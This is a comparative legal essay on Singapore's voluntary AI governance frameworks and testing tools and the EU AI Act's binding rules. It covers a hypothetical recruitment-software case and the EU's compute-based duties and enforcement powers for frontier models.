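# How legal scholars compare Singapore's voluntary AI governance with the EU AI Act

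## What Singapore recommends and what the EU requires

Singapore and the European Union both set out in detail how companies should build and use artificial intelligence, and much of what they say overlaps, such as explaining decisions, checking data for bias, and keeping a person in charge. They differ in legal force. Singapore's government publishes voluntary frameworks and free testing software. For enforcement, it relies on its general law and a few statutes about particular uses, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. The EU passed a single law for all sectors, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024. Companies that break it face fines.

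Lawyers describe the contrast as soft law versus hard law. Soft law is non-binding rules or guidance meant to influence conduct, while hard law is binding rules that an authority or court can enforce. A company that ignores soft law breaks no binding rule, though it may lose customers or the goodwill of the agency that wrote the guidance.

*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) calls Singapore's version of soft law "quasi-regulation", a term it takes from the legal scholar Jerrold Soh and his co-authors. It places quasi-regulation between co-regulation and direct regulation on a scale that starts with industry self-regulation. Under quasi-regulation, the government presses businesses to follow certain norms without writing those norms into formal regulation. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that most countries mix the categories, but the label fits Singapore fairly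 well because a state agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), leads the drafting with industry's help. IMDA both regulates and promotes the digital economy. The three scholars also think comparisons with slower-moving jurisdictions should take into account that Singapore's government can legislate quickly when it chooses to.

### Singapore's frameworks

The oldest of the voluntary documents is the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), which Singapore launched at Davos in January 2019. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is part of IMDA, published the revised text, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a year later. The framework's two principles are that organisations using AI to make decisions should keep the process explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be "human-centric", with people's well-being and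 safety put first in its design and use.

The rest is practical guidance in four areas:

- **Internal governance:** who answers for the AI system, what training staff need, and how the firm controls risk.
- **Human involvement:** how much of each decision to leave to the machine.
- **Operations management:** the quality of the data, and how to select, test and maintain the model.
- **Communication:** what to disclose to customers and other affected people, and how they can respond.

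The commission offers a specific method for deciding how much to involve people in an AI system's decisions. A firm estimates how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, then picks one of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses software to suggest diagnoses. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take control. With the human out of the loop, the system acts alone. The commission's example is an online shop that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides what to buy, so the shop can let the system act alone.

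Firms may adopt the parts of the framework that suit them. The commission intended it for organisations that deploy AI at scale, and excluded those whose off-the-shelf software merely gained an AI feature in an update. It also warned that firms following the framework must still obey existing law.

In May 2024, Singapore published a separate document on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (the GenAI Framework) has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. Its intended readers include policymakers as well as companies. On accountability, for instance, the GenAI Framework suggests dividing liability according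 to how much control each party in the development chain has, and it raises no-fault insurance as a possible safety net.

The newest framework, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps. Published in January, it again has four parts. Organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to act responsibly. They can limit risks by, for example, restricting which tools and databases an agent can reach. IMDA wants human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps, and regular audits of whether the approvers are still paying attention. It updated the text on 20 May 2026 and kept the four parts, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MLex's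 *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reported that the revision drew on comments from more than 60 companies and expanded the guidance on systems of several agents.

### How AI Verify works

IMDA launched AI Verify in May 2022 for companies that want to show customers they have followed this advice. It combines a checklist with software that runs some of the checks. The checklist covers 11 governance principles, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* groups into five pillars.

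| Pillar | Principles | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about the use of AI | Transparency | Records of what the company told affected people |
| Understanding how a model decides | Explainability; reproducibility | Technical test of which inputs drove a result; logs of data and model versions |
| Safety and resilience | Safety; security; robustness | Risk assessments; technical test with unexpected inputs |
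| Fairness | Fairness; data governance | Technical test of error rates across groups; records of where data came from |
| Human management and oversight | Accountability; human agency and oversight; inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Documents on who is responsible and who can override the system |

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* consists mostly of process checks. Each check names an outcome, a step towards it and the evidence that would show the step was taken. For example, a firm that picks a hard-to-explain model should have a record of its reasons, its risk assessment and the trade-offs it accepted. The user marks each check "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and adds an explanation if needed. The software adds technical tests for three of the principles (fairness, explainability and robustness), then produces a report the company can show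 to others.

The company can do all this itself without its data or model leaving its own systems, or it can bring in an outside auditor. Either way, there is "no pass or fail", as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) puts it. A company uses the tool to support its own claims about a system, and a clean report does not certify that the system is safe or unbiased. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA intended at the pilot stage to collect thresholds for particular uses and add them later.

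The original software worked only on supervised-learning models, which learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories or predict a number. It could not test generative AI, but descriptions from 2023 and 2024 that mention this limit are now out of date. On 29 May 2025 the AI Verify Foundation extended the checklist to generative systems. The online edition of its *AI Verify Testing Framework* now lists 106 checks, ranging from one for explainability to 17 for safety. These seem to be only the checks for generative AI, because six of them cover fairness, while the full document has eleven fairness checks, five of which apply only to traditional models.

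The technical tests for generative AI run on a separate tool, Project Moonshot. It tests large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, on benchmarks, which resemble standard exam questions. It also automates red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad output (AI Verify Foundation, 2024).

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) sets out a method for testing finished applications. It covers five risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts written to defeat the safeguards. Testers first judge the application's outputs without examining its internal workings. If the results are poor, they examine components such as filters and the model's standing instructions. Each organisation sets its own passing score, on the grounds that a medical diagnosis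 tool needs more accuracy than a customer-enquiry bot.

### What the AI Act demands

An EU regulation takes effect without national legislation. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that it binds private companies directly and that individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell an AI system in the EU or if the system's output affects people there. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

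The EU's requirements depend on which of four risk tiers an AI system falls into. The EU bans practices in the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starts in December 2026.

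Most of the Act's obligations apply to the second tier, high risk. This tier covers safety components of products and infrastructure, and AI used for sensitive purposes such as marking exams, scoring credit or sorting CVs. The third tier, limited risk, mainly requires transparency. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are minimal risk, and the Act adds almost no obligations for them. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, have separate rules.

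For a high-risk system, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the core requirements. The provider must:

- find and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and keep it current;
- build in automatic logging of events;
- give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits;
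- design the system so that a person can oversee it, override it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Other articles also require a quality management system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules but kept the basic list.

Before selling a system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, the provider does this alone, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. It checks its quality management system against the Act, compares the technical documentation with each requirement, and verifies that it designed the system, and will monitor it, as the documents describe. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and enters it in an EU database. If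 the system changes substantially, it must be assessed again. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices.

### An example: software that screens job applicants

A hypothetical company in Singapore makes recruitment software that reads CVs, predicts which applicants a recruiter would shortlist, and passes on the top 20. Its customers include an employer in Singapore and one in Germany.

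For the Singapore customer, the Model Framework advises the maker and employer to weigh the harm of a wrong rejection. That harm is serious for the applicant and probably not rare, which points to keeping a recruiter in the loop. The design described here does so only in part, since the recruiter sees the top 20 applicants and nobody looks at the rest. The framework also advises telling applicants about the software and the factors it considers, and offering them a way to appeal.

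With AI Verify, the maker would list the sensitive features, such as sex and race. For these, the foundation's checklist refers users to Singapore's own fair-employment guidelines. The maker would then choose a fairness metric and run the test. Suppose it chooses the false negative rate, the share of suitable applicants whom the program rejects. If the test data contain 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women, and the program rejects 10 of the men and 20 of the women, the rates are 10% and 20%. The report shows that gap, and the company decides whether it is acceptable. But if the test data count applicants as suitable because past recruiters shortlisted them, the test treats any biased decisions by those recruiters as correct.

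If the software ran on an LLM, the Starter Kit's two bias tests would apply. Parity testing compares results across groups. Perturbation testing changes one attribute in an application, such as the candidate's sex, and checks whether the result changes. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for this risk because the definition of fairness depends on the use. If the software were an agent that sent out rejections by itself, the agentic framework would also apply. IMDA lists biased hiring decisions among the harms that framework covers.

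None of this binds the maker, but some existing law does bind the parties, and most of it applies to the employer. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists the main rules. The Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices call for selection on merit, whatever tool the employer uses. Although they are soft law, the Ministry of Manpower can punish an employer that disregards them by restricting its permits to hire foreign workers. The Workplace Fairness Act, which Parliament passed in January 2025, will put protection against discrimination into statute, probably from the end of 2027. Guidance from October 2025 on AI in hiring confirms that employers remain accountable for the decisions.

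The Personal Data Protection Act lets an employer use applicants' data without consent when it needs the data to judge their suitability, but the employer must use the data reasonably and keep it secure. The Act also covers the program's maker when it handles personal data. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception that may let the maker use such data without consent to improve an existing product, including to check a training set for bias. The maker's other duties come from its contract and the law of negligence. A rejected applicant who sued the maker for negligence would have to prove a duty of care, a breach and a resulting loss, which is hard when nobody can explain why the program scored a CV as it did.

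The AI Act applies to the German sale, and this time most of the burden falls on the maker. The European Commission names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal records is profiling. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker must meet all the requirements, complete the conformity assessment, and appoint a representative in the EU. A feature that read emotions from video interviews could be banned outright.

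The German employer must also assign a competent person to oversee the software, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Applicants seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the software's role in it.

Recruitment software falls under internal control, so the maker can test its own product in Germany, as in Singapore, perhaps with the same staff and data. In Singapore, the test produces a report that the maker may publish or keep private. In the EU, the maker must sign a declaration that makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance, and keep the supporting file for ten years. Authorities can demand that file and order the product off the market. Breaching the provider's duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for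 small firms.

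## Three scholarly verdicts on the two approaches

Scholars disagree about how much Singapore loses by not requiring that signed declaration or backing it with a fine. Some think soft law suits the country, some want it to prepare binding rules, and others think the contrast between soft and hard law is a poor way to compare the two systems. Much of this literature comes from Singapore Management University, so agreement within it is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

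### Soft law suits Singapore

*Assurance as Infrastructure*, an August 2026 article by Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science, makes the fullest recent case for Singapore's approach. Lim starts by denying that the approach is mostly voluntary, and describes three layers of governance, only the last of which is largely non-binding.

The bottom layer is existing law, such as data protection, cybersecurity and online safety law, which regulators already enforce. The layer above it consists of narrow statutes that Parliament passes when existing law can't adequately address a particular harm. In late 2024, for example, Parliament took about five weeks to ban deepfakes of candidates in election advertising. The Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets police order banks to temporarily restrict a person's accounts if the police have reason to believe the person may send money to a scammer.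 In Lim's account, Singapore regulates the harm, regardless of the technology involved.

The top layer is AI assurance, the testing and documentation that show others how a system performs. It includes AI Verify and a Health Sciences Authority scheme that lets selected public healthcare institutions develop AI medical software without the usual licence and registration. In exchange, the institutions accept safeguards such as clinician oversight, and give notice before deployment.

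Lim's premise is that "demonstrable trust can do some of the work" of a general AI statute. Businesses and public agencies will use AI in important systems only if they trust it, so developers have a commercial reason to produce evidence that it is trustworthy. Government buyers, insurers and large customers may start to insist on that evidence, which would make the voluntary guidance a requirement in practice. The weakness is that this pressure depends on buyers. A bank can refuse to buy software that comes without test results, but a person denied a loan by that software isn't the buyer and can't apply the same pressure.

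Scholars give two reasons why voluntary governance suits Singapore in particular. Lim argues that a small, open economy cannot change how companies build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) through domestic statutes alone. Allen and colleagues add a diplomatic reason. The US, the EU and China have each chosen a different way to regulate AI, and a small country that imports most of its technology can avoid a clash with any of them by not writing binding rules of its own.

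The size argument is strong for frontier models and much weaker for everything else. Singapore has full authority over a local bank or employer that uses AI, and many of the AI Act's high-risk rules concern such uses. It also has some power over foreign companies, since by Lim's own account it has issued directives to Meta, Apple and Google under its online harms law.

Speed is another reason. IMDA revised its agentic framework four months after publishing it, while the EU had to pass an amending regulation to change the AI Act's timetable. Allen and colleagues think binding AI legislation is "probably the most challenging form of regulation to get right", partly because AI is so hard to define. With soft law, regulators can find out what works before they decide what to mandate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) accepts that Singapore's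 guidance can change faster than legislation and can help firms before anyone agrees on binding rules. It also points out that the guidance creates no penalties and no general right of redress.

Singapore's Parliament passed an election law in five weeks, however, so slow lawmaking is a weak reason to avoid statutes. Uncertainty is a better reason, because nobody has settled what error rate is acceptable in a hiring program, whereas everyone could say what was wrong with a fake video of a candidate. But this reason should weaken as testing improves.

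Lim says the system moves fastest on harms that citizens can see, such as scams and election deepfakes. A CV filter that rejects too many women is harder to notice, and the women may never learn why they heard nothing back.

The remaining argument, which Verstappen makes in *AI Governance in Singapore* (2025), a brief for the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, is that consultation teaches officials what the technology can and cannot do and gives companies early notice of what regulators care about. His longer study, *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (2025), lists Apple, Facebook, Google and IBM among the companies that advised on the Model Framework, and Adobe, Microsoft and Visa among those that contributed to the GenAI Framework. The experts he interviewed consistently said that the frameworks gave useful guidance and that they could turn to officials when something was unclear.

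Verstappen also cites a familiar criticism from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, that companies have the most power to shape such rules and the least interest in being regulated. Verstappen's interviews don't resolve this criticism, because he spoke to academics, industry leaders and policy professionals. They are better placed to judge whether the process works for participants than whether it protects the people whom AI systems assess.

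Allen and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to Singapore's approach but have two doubts. They ask whether voluntary compliance will still provide enough protection as AI becomes ubiquitous, especially now that generative AI has brought new risks of misinformation and loss of privacy. They also write that the lack of strict rules raises questions about long-term accountability, and suggest that stronger accountability measures might help, though they do not specify any.

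They also doubt that other countries can copy the model. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published an AI guide in early 2024 whose principles closely follow Singapore's Model Framework. But Singapore's neighbours have very different economies, regulatory cultures and institutions, and Allen and colleagues warn that parts of the approach may not translate "well (or at all)". Lim likewise says it "may not be a universal template". His three layers help explain why. Companies in Singapore have reason to take guidance seriously because regulators enforce the law underneath it and Parliament can add to that law quickly. Companies in a country that copied only the guidance would face neither pressure.

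Public trust matters too. Lim expects the government to have less room for manoeuvre if people lose their jobs to AI or if AI fails to reduce scams. The evidence that Singaporeans trust AI is thin. Allen and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 210 people, in which just over 67% had used generative AI and 69% of those users described the experience as positive.

### Singapore should prepare binding rules

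Pang (2025), in *A comparative analysis of artificial intelligence regulation*, describes Singapore's policy as wait-and-see, with no hard regulation before 2026, and makes recommendations for the hard law that might follow. The article covers what could drive a move to hard law, how far the law should reach and what features it might have. Pang compares the EU, China and South Korea, and looks to the Asian jurisdictions in particular because their legal, social and commercial circumstances are closer to Singapore's.

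That choice of models weakens the objection that a binding AI law would have to be imported from Europe. Prabhakar and colleagues show that the Asian laws differ considerably from the AI Act and from each other. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines support for industry with legal duties. It separates "high-impact" AI, used in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, from "high-performance" AI, defined partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. It also requires some foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country.

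China had no single AI law as of August 2026. It has added rules one at a time, on synthetic media in 2022, on generative AI services in 2023 and on labels for synthetic content in 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues think this lets China act quickly but makes the limits of the whole regime harder to see. China's method, though not its politics, resembles Singapore's practice of passing narrow statutes.

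Japan, which is not one of Pang's three cases, takes an approach between the two. Under its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, the government can request information from companies, issue guidance and publicly disclose non-compliance, but it cannot fine anyone. A similar law would give Singapore's agencies a legal basis for requesting information without making it an offence to breach the Model Framework.

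*A Difficult Act to Maintain*, an autumn 2025 letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes a more limited proposal, that a "sector-based 'hardening' of regulation might well be in order" as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale. Its author directs the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University, as Allen did when he co-wrote his paper. The letter describes the light touch as a political and economic choice that leaves market actors to build most of the infrastructure. It also disputes the idea that innovation needs protection from government, arguing that US defence spending and East Asian industrial policy paid for much of the technology.

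The letter's point that public money helped to create AI is a fair correction, but it supports the case less than the letter implies, because it is little evidence of whether a new legal duty would slow down a hospital or a start-up today. The case for binding rules in particular sectors is stronger when it rests on the size of the possible harm and on whether a regulator knows what to require.

The EU's experience should caution anyone who wants Singapore to legislate early. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the AI Act's operation depends on unfinished technical standards and on authorities with enough staff and expertise. Passing a law first gives companies a deadline, but it does not remove the need to work out how to test for compliance.

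Singapore's government has not committed to either course, though ministers have begun to talk differently. In August 2026 Lim wrote that the government had no immediate plans for a general AI law. On 17 September Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post. She wrote that air passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) quotes her as adding, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI."

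Lee (2026) was more cautious in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reporting that AI "may eventually need" such a regime. The comparison points towards binding rules, since no airline can opt out of aviation law. But Teo also said that safeguards for AI were still taking shape and needed more research. She described current work to develop tests, learn to evaluate advanced models and give organisations practical guidance, which is the existing policy.

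In early October, Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Her colleague Tan Kiat How said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for AI agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). On 4 November, another colleague, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). These statements do not show whether Singapore will legislate, because safeguards and standards can be voluntary or compulsory.

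Singapore has been bolder internationally. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safety in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). This fits Lim's point about size, because a treaty might reach the companies that build frontier models, which would be difficult with a Singaporean statute alone.

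Parliament's past actions suggest that the most likely binding measure is a narrow statute on one high-risk use, or perhaps on AI agents. A Singaporean equivalent of the whole AI Act looks much less likely. Allen and colleagues predicted in January 2025 that Singapore's approach would not change radically in the near future, but that a scandal or shock could lead it to regulate a particular sector quickly.

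### "Soft versus hard" is the wrong comparison

Loo and Findlay (2025), in *Juxtaposing approaches to risk-based AI governance in different 'rights' contexts*, reject comparisons that divide Europe from Asia based on assumptions about universal human rights. They find these comparisons simplistic and poorly informed by theory and history. In their reading, the EU and Singapore both favour frontier technologies for the sake of economic growth and both want economic and social improvement, but a subtle difference in how they understand risk separates them.

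Loo and Findlay take their theory from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described a "double movement" in which markets break free of social control and society then pushes back. They see recent AI governance as a similar response to data and technology that have become detached from social life, one that works by managing risk and assigning responsibility. They prefer neither jurisdiction's approach. They conclude that a more convincing comparison would look at structures, organisations and interactions in the particular communities where people use AI.

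For the recruitment software described earlier, this might mean watching how recruiters in Singapore and Germany treat the program's top 20 candidates before asking which law is stricter. If recruiters in both countries never look past that list, the results may be the same. The two approaches would still differ in legal force, because only the rejected applicant in Germany will have the AI Act's right to an explanation.

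Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, question whether the EU's approach is based on rights. They say most scholars accept Anu Bradford's account in *Digital Empires* (2023), in which the EU regulates technology to protect rights, while the US gives priority to markets and China to state control. Mei and Sag argue that EU law uses rights as tools for managing risk and keeping a union of many states stable. They trace this approach to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, after which European states tried to prevent any one of them from dominating the rest. They then compare EU and US rules, but not Singapore's, in five fields, including privacy, healthcare and employment.

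If Mei and Sag are right, the AI Act and the Model Framework have more in common than their legal status suggests, because both match safeguards to the expected harm. It would also be harder to treat the EU as the standard that Singapore fails to meet. Mei and Sag want supporters of the EU's rules to provide evidence that they work better, rather than rely on the moral weight of the word "rights".

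The historical argument is the weakest part of Mei and Sag's case. The balance of power among European states in the 17th century is little evidence of what the AI Act's drafters wanted. Managing risk and protecting rights are also compatible. The Act sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, so rights help determine what counts as a risk. The plainer claim that EU AI law is a form of risk regulation is much easier to accept. They acknowledge that the legal scholar Margot Kaminski had made a similar observation without attacking the language of rights. For the rejected applicant, being able to use the right matters more than why lawmakers created it.

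Verstappen keeps the contrast between the two systems but divides it into three pairs, each with its own trade-offs.

| What he compares | Singapore | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Soft law and hard law | Agencies can update and test guidance quickly, but cannot enforce it | Clear, uniform rules that authorities can enforce, but that may lag behind the technology |
| Collaborative and top-down rulemaking | Draws on industry's expertise, but gives industry a large say | Starts from public values, but companies may not internalise the rules |
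| Sector-specific and risk-based rules | Detailed standards that fit their context | One standard of protection, with categories too broad to reflect differences between sectors |

The two sides of the last pair are more alike than they appear. Verstappen himself quotes Singapore's national AI strategy, under which interventions should be "risk-based, tiered, and adapted for specific vertical sectors", and the EU's high-risk tier names particular uses. He gives no drawback for Singapore in this pair, but one possible drawback is that a company working in several sectors may face different guidance in each.

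Verstappen's most doubtful claim is that the risk of industry influence "does not arise in top-down regulatory models" because companies have little say in how the rules are made. Lawmakers can adopt a law from the top down and still be influenced by companies beforehand, and the brief presents no evidence about lobbying over the AI Act. He also accepts that industry takes part in implementing the Act. This matters because companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply, so those who help write the standard help decide what the law requires in practice.

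A month later, Verstappen repeated much of this passage in his longer report but left the claim out. The report's footnotes cite an article by Marta Gamito and Christopher Marsden on the role of standards in the AI Act, whose title raises the question of whether the Act is "co-regulation". It is fair to say that Singapore gives companies a more open role in drafting, but neither of Verstappen's texts supports the claim that the EU's method removes their influence.

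Another way to compare governments is to score what their documents cover, rather than whether their rules are soft or hard law. Luna, Tan, Xie and Jiang did this for generative AI in a 2024 study, which Allen and colleagues summarise. They listed 15 governance processes from official documents in six jurisdictions, then checked how well each jurisdiction covered them. The EU and the US appeared to cover them more comprehensively than the others.

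Singapore did well on testing models, ethical design and aligning AI with ethics and human rights. It was the only one of the six to deal fully with assessing and reducing toxic output. It covered five processes only partly and had significant gaps in five, including users' rights and control over their data and AI-generated decisions. The summary puts "Managing Distribution & Access Control" in both groups, which must be a mistake, so it is unclear whether Singapore partly covers that process or largely misses it.

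These scores measure coverage on paper, not legal force. The US scored well alongside the EU, yet Prabhakar and colleagues point out that it has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The results are also dated, because the US government revoked its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and Singapore has since published its agentic framework and its guide to testing LLM applications.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose scoring a country's whole collection of laws, guidance and institutions, and recording separately whether each measure is binding. Singapore could then score highly for describing a practice in detail but differently for legally requiring it. In the hiring example, AI Verify's fairness checks would raise the score for detail but not for legal force. The Workplace Fairness Act would count towards legal force once it takes effect, even though it is not an AI law.

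## What each authority can compel from frontier developers

The difference in legal force is greatest for the companies that build frontier models. The European Commission can demand documents from them, inspect their models and order a model off the market. Singapore has no AI law that lets an agency do any of this. But the Commission has held these powers only since August 2026, and by early December it had used only the power to demand documents.

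### Which models the EU rules cover

The European Commission explains that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, like the rest of the Act, bind companies based outside the EU. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, Article 53 requires all providers of these models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

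The Act places heavier duties on models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as amended to July 2026, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, sometimes after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

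A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With 15 trillion tokens, it would take 9 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold.

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A provider may therefore contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The experts who drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few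 years, and urged the Commission to update it or let providers contest it quickly. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the July 2026 text still sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth of South Korea's.

A provider in this class must notify the Commission. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets out its four other duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
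- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much or prescribe particular tests. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail.

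### The Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page starts with a risk framework that each signatory writes for itself. For each systemic risk, the signatory defines severity tiers, explains which ones it considers acceptable and describes the safeguards each would require. It also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model.

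Before release, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute.

Companies set their own limits, much as IMDA's Starter Kit lets each organisation choose its passing score. But the EU requires a signatory to justify its limits and report to the AI Office on how it applied them.

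The Code is more specific about incidents. A signatory sends its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code as an accepted way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Providers that comply with such a standard will receive a presumption of conformity, which means the authority starts by assuming that they meet the duties the standard covers. The Code does not create this presumption, but commentators often overstate its legal effect. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, for example, writes that following the Code brings a "presumption of conformity".

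Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that, for companies that sign the Code, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it. Other companies must explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

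*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The list includes none of the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

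The Code is therefore soft law, like Singapore's GenAI Framework, but unlike the Framework it is backed by binding law. Meta can refuse the Code and still owe every duty in Article 55, while a developer that ignores the GenAI Framework owes no corresponding duty in Singapore.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission exercises its powers over these providers through the AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and any further information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fine for a false or incomplete answer.

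Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a developer's model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model, or other technical means, and it can ask for source code. For an ordinary compliance check, the office must first request documents, and it may evaluate the model only if the information it gathers is insufficient. It can skip that step when investigating a systemic risk. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

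Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This list omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

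The Act calls all of these "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which matches the usual maximum for high-risk systems. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first show intent or negligence and hear the company, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

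These powers have limits. The Act does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model. A fine may be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, although it could still lose access to the EU market. Recalling a model would achieve little if the developer had already published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone could have kept a copy.

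### One frontier model under both regimes

A hypothetical developer in California trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells access to it over the internet. The developer has customers in Germany and Singapore but no office in either country.

To serve the German customers, the developer must notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. If its tests show that the model can find and exploit software flaws, the developer must assess and reduce that risk. If it signed the Code, it must also apply its own framework before release. If the AI Office doubts the results, it can demand the test records and then access to the model. Stan (2026) stresses in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request, even if the model itself complies with the rules.

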